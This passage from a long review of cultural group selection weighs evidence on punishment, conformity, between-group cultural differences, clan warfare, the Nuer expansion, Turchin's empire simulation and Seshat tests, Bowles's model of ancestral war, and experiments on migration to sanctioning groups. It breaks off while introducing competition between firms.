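Punishing people takes time, uses up goodwill and sometimes provokes retaliation. A member who obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others avoids these burdens and still enjoys the order that the punishers maintain. The second-order free-rider problem is that if others copy him, punishment disappears, and so does cooperation.

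Under the moralistic strategy, individuals also punish those who do not punish, which solves the problem of people leaving punishment to others. Critics find this solution too convenient, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end.

Another solution works because punishers lose little when few people defect. Suppose that cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.2, that a defector loses 0.8 if everyone in the group punishes him, and that a punisher would lose 0.8 if everyone else defected. Each punisher then loses 0.4 if half the group defects, but only 0.008 if 1% does. When defectors are that rare, a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing, even if conformity is far too weak to sustain cooperation directly. Joseph Henrich and Boyd worked out this argument in 2001. It makes the weak experimental evidence for conformism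 less damaging, though the group still has to reach a state where defectors are rare.

Competition between groups may also sustain punishment. Boyd and colleagues simulated 128 groups of 128 people, using the same values of 0.2 and 0.8. Groups with fewer cooperators were more likely to die out. Individuals learned whether to cooperate from one person and whether to punish from another, so within a group punishers were no more likely than others to be cooperators. When learners responded strongly to differences in payoff, about 40% of people punished and about 90% cooperated. When they responded weakly, punishment nearly vanished and cooperation fell to about 30%. With the strong response, punishers kept defectors rare in the groups where punishment was common, and those groups survived more often, which offset the small loss punishers suffered within their groups.

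Punishment may burden punishers less than it appears to. People can punish a known cheat by refusing to help, which saves them effort, and punishers may earn a reputation for trustworthiness. Groups can also set rules that let punishers keep the fines.

Finally, people may punish because they have come to care about the norm itself. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* draws on evidence that children first learn local norms in particular settings, and that complying with a norm later activates the brain's reward circuits. In its model, people weigh material gain against the satisfaction of complying, and the weight they give to each can evolve.

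Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to uphold norms or to get better treatment for themselves. Participants in their experiments used people's records of cheating others to avoid being cheated themselves, but did not single out those with such records for punishment. They made little effort to reform defectors who threatened only other people. They cooperated more with defectors they had punished than with defectors they had let off, as one would expect if punishment were a way of bargaining for better treatment.

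This is good evidence against the idea that people indiscriminately punish any breach of a norm. But nobody in the experiments stood to lose anything by failing to punish, whereas in the 1992 model the threat of such a loss keeps people punishing. And if most victims retaliate on their own behalf, theft may become unprofitable even though no one is trying to enforce a norm against it. Self-interested punishment is less able to sustain norms whose breach harms nobody in particular, such as a duty to fight or to pay taxes.

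### Coordination, accents and institutions

Some norms need no enforcement, because people do badly if they differ from those around them. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road risks a crash. In the earlier example of traders with two customs for settling debts, a trader who switched alone would keep meeting partners who used the old custom, even if the new one were better for everybody. Migrants adopt the local custom for the same reason. Following such a norm often requires no sacrifice once it is common, so coordination explains lasting differences between groups better than it explains why people make sacrifices.

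Markers such as dialect can strengthen these differences. A trader cannot see which custom a stranger uses, but she can hear his accent. If accent and custom tend to go together, she does better by dealing with and learning from people who sound like her. People with the local accent but the foreign custom then do worst of all, so accent and custom become more closely linked. Richard McElreath, Boyd and Richerson modelled this process in 2003. The effect should be strongest near the boundary between two groups, where people most often meet someone with different norms. Locals are also less likely to imitate a newcomer who still sounds foreign.

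Institutions can keep groups different because outsiders find them hard to copy. A court depends on what judges, clerks, lawyers and police each know about their own work, and none of them could write down the whole system. The economist Douglass North pointed out that many Latin American countries modelled their constitutions on the US constitution in the nineteenth century, with very different results. They could not copy the habits that made the text work. This difficulty helps selection between groups by preserving their differences, but it also hinders selection by slowing the spread of good institutions.

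### How different neighbouring groups are

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared the cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. For culture they used answers to the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes and beliefs on subjects such as religion, family and politics. They treated each question like a gene and the different answers like its variants, and calculated FST, the share of variation that lies between countries. The median values Khan reports are 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes. Bell and his co-authors describe the difference as about tenfold, but by these medians it is closer to twentyfold.

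The table below compares these values with others. Its last column shows the benefit a norm must produce per unit of cost, based on the condition FST > c/b. Cost here means the cost that remains after rewards and punishments.

| Groups compared | Trait | FST | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries (median) | Survey answers | 0.066 | 15 |
| Neighbouring countries (median) | Genes | 0.003 | 313 |
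| Pairs of herding peoples in Kenya | 49 norms | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |
| Clans or territorial sections within those peoples | 49 norms | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |
| Ethnic groups within one country | Survey answers | 0.01–0.02 | 50–100 |
| Neighbouring ethnic groups in Kasai, DR Congo | Genes | 0.002 at most | at least 500 |

Groups differ much more in culture than in genes, which gives selection between groups a stronger effect on culture. But uncompensated sacrifice would still need to produce 15 units of benefit for each unit of cost, and these figures do not suggest that competition between countries could easily sustain it. They are much more favorable to the punishment account, where the remaining cost is close to zero.

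The comparison with genes may also be misleading for the distant past. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that ancestral groups were smaller and may have differed more genetically than modern nations do. The economist Samuel Bowles has used a genetic FST of 0.076, which is about the same as the FST for survey answers. According to Handley and Mathew, critics consider that estimate inflated.

These numbers also may not describe distinct groups. If customs change gradually across a landscape, people who live far apart will differ even without a boundary between them, and a researcher who divides them into groups will still measure a positive FST. Among the Kenyan herders, cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93. The differences can also change over time. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* summarises an analysis of World Values Survey data from 76 countries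 over 40 years, which suggests that values diverged globally while countries in the same region became more alike.

Surveys also record what people say, which can differ from what they do. The anthropologist Lee Cronk found that Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but take better care of their daughters, and researchers have found the same mismatch among Tibetan herders. In other cases, such as food-sharing among the Samburu of Kenya, stated norms and behavior agree well. Selection between groups can act only on behavior, so a high FST for stated values may exaggerate the scope for such selection.

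### Do groups differ by chance or because people adapt to their neighbours?

In 2008 Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and several colleagues argued that cultural transmission can make it harder for altruism to evolve. They compared altruism that passes from parent to child, as genes do, with altruism that people learn from others, and found that the learned kind spread under a narrower range of conditions. When altruism passes from parent to child, helpful groups produce extra offspring who emigrate, which reduces competition among the offspring at home. Social learning has no equivalent way to reduce this competition.

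Boyd and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every form of cultural transmission favours cooperation. They accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions. In the models of Lehmann and colleagues, people respond so weakly to the payoffs of different behaviours that the flow of ideas between groups outweighs this response. Any lasting difference between groups comes from chance, because members of a small group happen to have learned from the same few people.

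Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which gave higher payoffs where it was more common. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other. At each step, learners compared themselves with another person, who came from outside the group 2% of the time, and were more likely to copy that person if that person was doing better. The simulation tracked relatedness, which in groups this large is almost the same as FST. Relatedness fell to about 0.2 when learners responded weakly to payoffs. It stayed at around 0.8 when they responded strongly, because newcomers who kept their old norm did badly and soon changed.

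However, strong learning keeps good norms out of a group as effectively as bad ones. In the simulation, a norm that benefited the group but was common in only one stayed there, because anyone who tried it elsewhere did badly. It could spread only if groups without it died out more often, or if people copied from a few neighbouring groups, so that one successful group could lead the next to adopt it.

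Lehmann and Feldman's finding that conformity hinders altruism has a similar explanation. In their model everyone joins a new random group each generation, so a group with many altruists breaks up before it can benefit from them. Boyd and colleagues expect conformity to help altruism if groups last.

Group size offers a way to test the two views. Differences that arise by chance are smaller between larger groups. With 2% outside contact, the formula that Boyd and colleagues take from Lehmann's work gives a relatedness of about 0.25 in groups of 100, but about 0.0003 in groups of 100,000. The Kenyan peoples range in size from about 60,000 to a million, and the FST between them is 0.087 or more. Chance and weak learning cannot produce differences that large unless there is much less contact between the groups or a few people have enormous influence.

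Lehmann and his co-authors suggested that influential people could keep groups different from one another. If each person copies one particular teacher with probability t, and otherwise a random member of the group, relatedness in a large group is t². For relatedness to reach 0.066, the median between countries, about a quarter of the population would have to learn from the same person. Boyd and colleagues cite a study in which people in a Fijian village of 210 named those they would ask about fishing, yams or medicinal plants. Even in a village this small, the probability that two people would learn from the same person was only 3% to 5%.

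Boyd and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about large groups. But most of the measured differences are far below the FST of 0.8 in their simulation of strong learning. Part of the gap may come from averaging over many beliefs, most of which nobody enforces, since FST exceeds 0.6 for some traits. Boyd and colleagues accept that chance may explain differences between villages or bands of the same people.

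### Villages of one people

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) challenged the cultural explanation for differences in cooperation between groups. Earlier experiments had found that people in different small-scale societies play economic games very differently, and supporters of cultural group selection had treated this as evidence of different norms. Lamba and Mace had people in 16 Pahari Korwa villages play a game in which they could contribute to a common pot, and also measured how much salt people took from a shared supply. Cooperation varied considerably between villages. They argued that it varied about as much as it did between societies, and that local ecology and demography, such as village size, could explain differences that others had attributed to culture.

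Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, objected to the comparison. Only 4% of the variation in the Korwa money game lay between villages, compared with 12% between societies in their first set of experiments. Those experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In their second set, 23.5% of the variation in offers lay between field sites and only 3% between communities within a site. They added that Lamba and Mace had tried dozens of explanatory variables, and that different ones mattered for money and for salt.

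Henrich and colleagues are right about the ultimatum game, but results from other games differ. In their reply, they report that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 27% of the variation in contributions to a common pot lay between villages. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* found that 42.9% of the variation in a rice-sharing game lay between 18 camps of the Agta, a people of the Philippines. People kept an average of 27% of the rice in one camp and all of it in another. Circumstances seem to explain much of the difference between camps, since the study's model predicts that people in a camp whose membership never changed would give away 68 percentage points more than people in a camp whose members had all changed.

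Differences of this kind may be large yet contribute nothing to selection between groups. If the Agta share more whenever their neighbours stay put, a generous camp will stop being generous when people start to move, and so has no lasting norm for other camps to acquire. Henrich and colleagues reply that norms can themselves adapt to local conditions, so a link with ecology does not rule out culture. They are right, but this also means that a single round of games cannot separate the two explanations.

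Comparing people who live in the same conditions but inherit different norms is a better test. The boundary between Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although many people have crossed it since. Beatrix Brügger, Rafael Lalive and Josef Zweimüller compared neighbouring communities on either side of it in Switzerland. They found that job seekers on the Romance-speaking side stayed unemployed longer than those on the German-speaking side, even though both sides are in the same country and often share a local labour market.

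## Spread by conquest and the disappearance of groups

Differences between groups can drive selection only if they affect which groups last. A norm spreads most slowly when the groups that hold it defeat, absorb or outlast those that do not. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, includes a peaceful version, in which a faster-growing group fills empty land before its neighbours do. In both versions selection acts on whole groups, whereas norms spread faster when individuals choose to copy or join a successful group.

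To show that conquest spread a norm, a researcher has to show that the norm helped its holders win and that more people came to hold it because they won. Conquerors do not always spread their culture. The Franks conquered Roman Gaul, but their descendants there ended up speaking a language derived from Latin. And a people that wins because it has more men or better horses will also bring its marriage customs, even if they did not help it win. Carlos Santana and colleagues wrote in 2016 that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a rival's traits, and that selection between groups may not explain which ones.

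Some evidence suggests that norms and institutions affect which groups win conflicts. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam (2002) found that democracies have been more likely than autocracies to win wars. Soldiers from democracies seem to fight more effectively, even after allowing for wealth and other measures of power. But democratic leaders also seem to choose wars they are more likely to win, which has nothing to do with soldiers' willingness to sacrifice. The Turkana, who beat and fine cowards, raid other peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men, most of them not close kin. Punishing cowardice plausibly helps them win, but neighbouring peoples raid in a similar way, so it may give nobody a lasting advantage.

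### Clan wars in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) asked whether groups disappear often enough for this process to matter. They used ethnographies from New Guinea, where anthropologists had recorded the outcomes of wars between small groups. The ethnographies covered peoples including the Mae Enga, the Maring, the Mendi, the Fore and Usurufa, and the Tor.

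The Mae Enga were one of the strongest cases. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died from war-related causes. From his records, Soltis and his co-authors calculated that 18% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin reports that extinction rates for all the peoples in the sample ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%.

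Extinction here means that a clan ceased to exist as a group, though most of its members usually survived. Typically a clan lost a war to a neighbour, and its people scattered to other clans where they had relatives. Richerson and colleagues point out that this kind of extinction cannot support genetic selection between groups, because the refugees take their genes with them into the successful groups. It can still support cultural selection between groups if the refugees adopt their hosts' norms.

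From these rates, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a trait that benefits the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, assuming that only groups without the norm disappear and that the surviving groups fill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. At the median rate, the ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, each generation. Going from 10% of groups to 90% multiplies that ratio by 81, which takes 24 generations.

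| Groups without the norm that disappear per generation | Time for the norm to go from 10% to 90% of groups |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate) | about 6,800 years |
| 16.7% (median) | about 600 years |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | about 290 years |

This calculation overstates how fast the norm spreads, because groups with the norm would lose wars too. If the norm only halved a group's risk of disappearing, the median case would take about 1,150 years. The calculation also assumes that no group loses the norm from within, so it applies best to norms that punishment or conformity already maintains. A process this slow could have shaped institutions over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, but it cannot explain a norm that spreads within a century.

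The New Guinea records contain little information about which norms the winning clans held, as Richerson and colleagues acknowledge. They show how often groups disappeared, but not whether the survivors differed from the losers in any way that mattered. Soltis and colleagues therefore measured how fast selection could work if it was operating.

Turchin thinks cultural group selection was hardly operating in New Guinea. Clans within an ethnic group fight each other, but they share a language and presumably most of their norms. The island has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole language groups have rarely eliminated one another. Handley and Mathew's figures from Kenya also support this view, because norms there differed much less between clans than between ethnic groups. If clans have nearly the same norms, replacing one clan with another changes those norms little, however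 often it happens.

Turchin attributes the pattern to mountains and dense forest, which keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian, then Turkic and Mongolic languages spread over thousands of kilometres. His explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. To predict larger and more cooperative societies, a researcher must now know both how intense warfare is and at what scale the warring groups differ from one another.

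### The Nuer and the Dinka

The expansion of the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, gives some idea of the winners' customs, which the New Guinea evidence does not. In *Nuer Conquest*, Kelly (1985) set out to explain how the Nuer quadrupled their territory between about 1820 and 1890, largely at the expense of the Dinka. Harold Schneider, who reviewed the book, describes the Nuer as an offshoot of the Dinka and culturally like them, which makes comparing the two peoples unusually useful.

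Kelly's explanation starts with bridewealth, the cattle that a husband's family gives to the bride's. According to the summary by Richerson and colleagues, the Nuer's bridewealth customs led them to maintain larger tribes than the Dinka did, so they could field larger forces when the two peoples fought. The connection may be that families that owe many cattle for each marriage need big herds and more pasture, and have reason to stay on good terms with the many relatives who help assemble a payment or receive a share of it.

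The victories clearly spread Nuer culture. Many Dinka lineages survived the fighting, and Nuer tribes absorbed many of their members into the Nuer social and political system. As in New Guinea, this absorption would have worked against selection on genes while still allowing selection on customs.

It is less certain that bridewealth caused the victories. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had earlier credited Nuer expansion to segmentary lineages, a form of organisation in which groups with a common ancestor quarrel with each other but unite against more distant enemies. *A Journey Made Them*, a study of the Mursi of Ethiopia, finds his argument persuasive but describes a comparable expansion by a people without such lineages. Segmentary lineages therefore cannot be necessary for this kind of expansion, though they may still have helped the Nuer. With only one pair of peoples to compare,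 it is hard to tell whether the Nuer won because of their marriage payments, their lineages or some other difference between them and the Dinka.

Whichever account is correct, the customs had little to do with fairness or honesty. Bridewealth moves cattle from one family to another, and it isn't obviously a sacrifice for the good of the group. If Kelly is right, it benefited the Nuer by helping them assemble enough men to take their neighbours' land. So although the Nuer case is good evidence that conquest can spread a custom, it is weak evidence that conquest spreads costly prosocial norms.

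### A simulation of war and empire

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) argues that war spread the institutions that hold together states of millions of people. It calls these institutions ultrasocial, and they include professional bureaucracies, systems of formal education, and a readiness to trust people outside one's own ethnic group. In this competition-dependent account, the benefits appear only in large societies, while the smaller units within them bear a cost that remains after all rewards and punishments. The institutions therefore tend to decay when a state falls apart.

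The simulation divides Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres on a side, of which 2,647 have agriculture. Each farming square contains a community that starts as an independent state and has a list of ultrasocial traits, each present or absent. Without war, communities lose these traits much more often than they gain them. If losing a trait were 20 times as likely as gaining it, for example, only about 5% of communities would have it at any time.

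States attack across their borders or along the coast. A state's power is 1 plus a constant times its number of squares times their average number of ultrasocial traits. If the constant were 1, a state of 10 squares averaging four traits would have a power of 41, and one of 10 squares averaging two traits would have a power of 21. The probability that the stronger state's attack succeeds is the difference between the two powers divided by their sum, here 20/62, or 32%. An attack by the weaker state always fails. Mountains add to the defender's power.

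A successful attacker annexes the square it attacked. The square may also take on all the winner's traits and lose any the winner lacks. This event, which Turchin and colleagues call ethnocide, may represent forced conversion, assimilation, or the expulsion or killing of the inhabitants. It is more likely if the attacker has military technologies such as chariots and cavalry, and less likely in mountains. At the start, these technologies exist only in squares that border the Eurasian steppe, and they gradually spread outwards. Large states can also break up, though ultrasocial traits make this less likely.

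To test the model, Turchin and colleagues mapped all states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They calculated how often each square belonged to such a state in each of three eras, and compared the results with the average of 20 simulation runs.

| Version of the model | Variation in the historical data explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
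| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology does not affect ethnocide | 16% |

Although its rules are simple, the full model puts the first large empires in Mesopotamia, Egypt and north China, and later ones in the Mediterranean and India, much as they arose in history. It explains about half the variation over a broad range of settings.

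But the comparison between versions does not test whether war mattered by spreading ultrasocial traits through selection between groups, because every version includes that mechanism. The version that explains only 16% still includes wars and ethnocide, and merely makes victory equally decisive everywhere, so its failure is evidence that the geography of horse warfare mattered.

The historical maps also record territory rather than norms, such as how far people in each square trusted strangers or how honest their officials were. Horses might have produced large states more directly, by allowing rulers to move troops quickly and extract tribute from distant subjects who gained nothing in return. A model based on that idea would probably put the early empires in many of the same places, but Turchin and colleagues did not compare such a model with their own. They chose the edge of the steppe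 as the starting point because military historians place many of the innovations there. The 7,941 data points are not all independent tests, since neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire.

Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, then used a statistical approach that does not depend on the simulation's rules. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. They were not more common where land had a naturally higher potential for productive farming. The researchers interpret a long history of farming as more time for institutions to develop, and closeness to the steppe as more intense war. Both interpretations are plausible, but the analysis does not directly include institutions or wars.

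### Tests on the Seshat databank

Seshat: Global History Databank contains coded historical and archaeological evidence about past societies, which lets researchers examine what came before increases in social complexity. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 17 possible causes from the major theories, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was rising agricultural productivity and new military technologies, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

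This test is stronger than the simulation because explanations unrelated to war could have fit the data better. It also gives farming a larger role than Currie and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because Currie and colleagues considered how productive the land could be, while the Seshat figures estimate actual harvests, in tons of the main carbohydrate crop per hectare per year.

Military technology is an imperfect measure of war. Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms Through Time*, a visualisation of the data, explains that the researchers use the sophistication and variety of a society's weapons as a proxy for how intensely it fought other societies. But a rich state can afford more kinds of weapons even if it seldom fights. Checking whether weapons or complexity changed first helps with this problem, but something else, such as growing trade, could still have encouraged both.

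The analysis also does not identify the mechanism. A state may grow after adopting cavalry because it conquers neighbours, because it copies their institutions, or because frightened villages accept a common ruler. In a 2021 summary of Seshat results, Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets concluded that the most important large-scale changes involved interactions between states, including cultural exchange and selective imitation as well as competition and warfare.

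Finally, complexity is different from prosociality. The measure of complexity includes governmental institutions, infrastructure, information systems and economic exchange, so an empire that depended on slavery and terror could score highly. Comparative research on wartime behaviour has so far found no clear link between a society's complexity and its fighters' willingness to sacrifice themselves for other group members. The Seshat tests make it likely that war helped to produce large states, but they don't show whether people in those states treated each other more fairly as a result. The databank's work on moralizing religion comes closer to addressing that question.

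### How deadly was ancestral war?

Cavalry and states appeared too recently to explain how human cooperation began. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) asked whether earlier wars between much smaller groups were deadly enough to favour costly altruism. He collected 15 archaeological estimates, some of which combine many sites, and estimates for eight hunter-gatherer populations that ethnographers had described. On average, war accounted for 14% of deaths.

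His model concerns genes, although it would work the same way for a cultural trait that children learn only from their parents. Groups meet in decisive wars, in which the winners take the losers' territory, double in size and split in two, while the losers die out. Altruists do nothing for their group except improve its chance of winning. Let d be the share of deaths due to war, s the effect of altruists on the chance of winning, and n the size of the group. Altruism can then spread if its cost is below

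c* = 4 · d · s · [FST/(1 − FST) + 1/n]

The cost is the altruist's direct loss of fitness, as a share of average fitness, and the model has no punishment or reward to offset it. The term 1/n is the altruist's own share of the benefit from a better chance of victory. Bowles set s at 2, so a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time.

He applied the formula to three Aboriginal populations in northern Australia, using an FST of 0.04 from genetic data for the region.

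| Population | Deaths due to war | Highest cost in groups of 26 | Highest cost in very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Even the lower figures allow substantial sacrifices. Without competition between groups, a 3% loss of fitness would reduce the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations. Bowles also considered a warrior who has a 20% chance of dying in a war that his side wins, while the men who hang back survive. At the average rate of war deaths, that risk amounts to a 2.8% loss of fitness.

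The result depends most on s, the effect of altruists on a group's chance of winning, which Bowles notes cannot be estimated for hunter-gatherers. If altruists made no difference to who won, the highest cost at which altruism could spread would be zero, however deadly the wars were. The result also depends on genetic FST, whose value is disputed. With an FST of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the Murngin figure for very large groups falls from 6.9% to 1.7%.

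The death rates are disputed too. The archaeological estimates range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia, though burials near that cemetery from the same period give only 3%. Nine of the 15 estimates date entirely from the last 7,000 years, and five come from California and British Columbia, so they may be a poor guide to the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. Bowles excluded farmers and herders but kept settled hunter-gatherers, reasoning that people in the richest areas were probably settled for at least part of the year during the Pleistocene too.

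Bowles listed biases in both directions. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish evidence of violence than its absence, and they cannot always tell a death in war from a murder within the group. On the other hand, many weapons leave no trace on a skeleton. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies. In more than half, the killer acted alone, and most looked more like homicide than war. Nearly half came from one people, the Tiwi, who are also in Bowles's sample. This seriously challenges the idea that mobile foragers were generally warlike. But the study counts lethal events rather than measuring their share of all deaths, and governments had often suppressed fighting before ethnographers arrived.

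Researchers disagree more broadly about whether war is older than our species or a recent development. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, calls this one of the most contentious topics in the evolutionary sciences, partly because many people assume the answer has important implications for human nature today. Those who think war is ancient point to lethal raids by chimpanzees, while those who think it is recent point to bonobos, which are equally closely related to us and are not known to kill members of other groups. Direct evidence of war in the Pleistocene is very limited. Bowles notes that foraging populations can grow by more than 2% a year in peaceful conditions, yet human numbers hardly rose in the 100,000 years before 20,000 years ago. Frequent war would help explain this slow growth, but so would famine and disease.

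Bowles argues that his model applies even more strongly to culture, because groups differ more in culture than in genes. He is right about FST, but his death rates are a poor measure of cultural selection. A defeated New Guinea clan could disappear as a group while most of its members survived, and a bloody war between two groups with the same norms would cause no cultural selection. Cultural group selection depends on how often groups broke up and whose norms the survivors adopted, and skeletons provide very little evidence of either.

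## Spread by copying, migration and competition between firms

Conquest may take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a norm through a region, but a norm can spread within a lifetime if people copy it from a more successful group, or join that group and adopt its customs. Competition between firms may also spread norms quickly, since firms fail far more often than clans do. But when behaviour changes this quickly, it is harder to show that it changed because some groups outdid others.

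### Copying a better-off neighbour

Punishment and coordination can keep bad norms in place as well as good ones, so they don't explain why norms that benefit the group are common. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) proposed that such norms spread because people imitate their more successful neighbours. They extended a standard model of imitation within one population to a population divided into groups.

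In the earlier example of traders with two customs for settling debts, two traders who both use the new custom gain 2 each, two who use the old one gain 1 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. If everyone in one town uses the new custom and everyone in the next town uses the old one, both customs are stable. Traders in the second town would gain more from the new custom only once more than a third of them used it.

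In each round, every trader compares her earnings with those of one other person, usually from her own town but sometimes from the other. If the two earn the same, she adopts the other person's custom half the time. Each unit more that the other person earns raises that probability by 25 percentage points, and each unit less lowers it by the same amount. Traders earn 1 in the old town and 2 in the new town, so a trader from the old town who compares herself with one from the new town switches with a probability of 75%, while the probability in the other direction is 25%.

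The better custom therefore enters the old town three times as fast as the worse one enters the new town. But almost everyone the first converts deal with still uses the old custom, so the converts do badly and many switch back. The new custom takes over only if traders adopt it faster than converts abandon it. With these numbers, that happens when more than about 5% of the old town's comparisons are with the new town, provided the new town keeps its own custom. At 10%, half the old town's traders use the new custom after 10 rounds and 96% after 14. At 2%, the new custom stalls at 3% or 4% of traders.

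A better norm spreads if people compare themselves with the successful group often enough, and the gap in earnings is large enough, to bring the norm past the point where people start to gain by following it. If the old town also has a neighbour on its other side that keeps the old custom, and its traders meet people from both neighbours equally often, outside comparisons must make up about 11% of the total for the better norm to spread. One successful group has almost no influence if people compare themselves with members of hundreds of groups, as in the simulation by Boyd and colleagues.

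Copying can be faster than conquest because its speed depends on how often people reconsider their habits. If the traders compare earnings once a year, the old town changes its custom in 14 years, less than one generation of New Guinea clan wars. Boyd and Richerson later estimated that a group-beneficial behaviour takes about twice as long to spread from one group to the next as an individually beneficial behaviour takes to spread within a group. Spreading across a whole region could still take a century or more, since each group has to adopt the behaviour before it can influence the next.

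Norms that spread this way are not costly on balance, because rewards and punishments make following them advantageous wherever they are common. Copying cannot sustain a norm whose followers always do worse than the free-riders around them, because people who learned it from a prosperous neighbour would soon notice the free-riders at home and copy them instead.

In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins asks whether the copying of norms from successful groups is group selection at all. He discusses a norm about drinking. Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care little about the future. If the norm spreads within a new group, he suggests, it must benefit the individuals who adopt it. That is true once the norm is common, but the first people in the new group to follow it are worse off for doing so. It becomes common only because another group's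 success keeps leading more people to adopt it. The process therefore involves selection between groups, although it does not explain self-sacrifice.

### Moving to a better-off group

People can also move to the successful group. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2009), Boyd and Richerson modelled migration towards societies that are richer, safer or more just. If newcomers adopt the local norms, the norms that make a society attractive gain followers even if nobody who stays behind in the other society changes their mind.

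Suppose two societies have 1,000 people each, and every year 2% of the poorer society's members move to the richer one while 1% of the richer society's members move the other way. The richer society grows until it has twice as many people as the poorer one, when the two flows are equal. The first half of that growth takes about 23 years. The poorer society never empties, because fewer people leave as it shrinks and more arrive as the richer one grows. Similarly, in Boyd and Richerson's model, attractive norms predominate without eliminating the others if local learning is strong enough to keep the societies different. If migration overwhelms local learning, the outcome also depends on the societies' initial sizes, so newcomers' norms can displace those of a small, attractive society.

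Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment on this kind of migration in 2006, and Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants played in populations of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a group with sanctions, whose members could reward and punish each other, and a group without them. They then received 20 units each and decided how much to put into their group's common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could then spend one unit to deduct three from another member or to give another member one. After every round, all 12 players saw what everyone in both groups had contributed and earned.

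At first, only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions. They contributed more than the players in the other group (12.7 units compared with 7.3) but earned less (38.1 compared with 44.4), because they spent so much on punishing free-riders. From about the fifth round, people who contributed a lot in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group, and players began to move. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions and contributed an average of 19.4 units, while the few players left in the other group contributed little or nothing.

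As soon as they joined the group with sanctions, 80% of players raised their contribution, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. About 63% also began to punish immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. By the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who did not. This small difference fits Henrich and Boyd's argument that punishers lose little when defectors are rare.

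Gürerk's further experiments showed that cooperation depended mainly on punishment rather than reward. A group that could punish but not reward did just as well, but cooperation declined in a group that could only reward. New players who received the results of earlier sessions were less reluctant to join the punishing group, and cooperation grew faster there. Seeing a group's success therefore speeds migration to it, much as it speeds copying.

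Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). In five laboratories, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% of players ended up in the group with sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw that group's members did not earn significantly more than other players. Unlike the original players, most participants in every laboratory chose the group with sanctions in the first round.

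These experiments are good evidence that migration can spread an enforced norm, at least among Europeans who can move freely. Real migrants face travel costs and closed borders, and seldom know exactly what people earn elsewhere. The result might also differ in places such as Muscat and Athens, where Herrmann and his colleagues found that players often punished high contributors. A group that punishes its best contributors may never earn enough to attract anyone.

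### Competition between firms

A firm needs its workers to do things that help everyone but that managers cannot fully monitor, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. Firms whose workers do not cooperate are more likely to fail, especially if they have many rivals. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele reasoned in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018) that competition between firms should therefore make workers more prosocial. They tested this with three sets of survey data and an experiment. They measured prosociality by using a standard survey question that asks whether people can generally be trusted.

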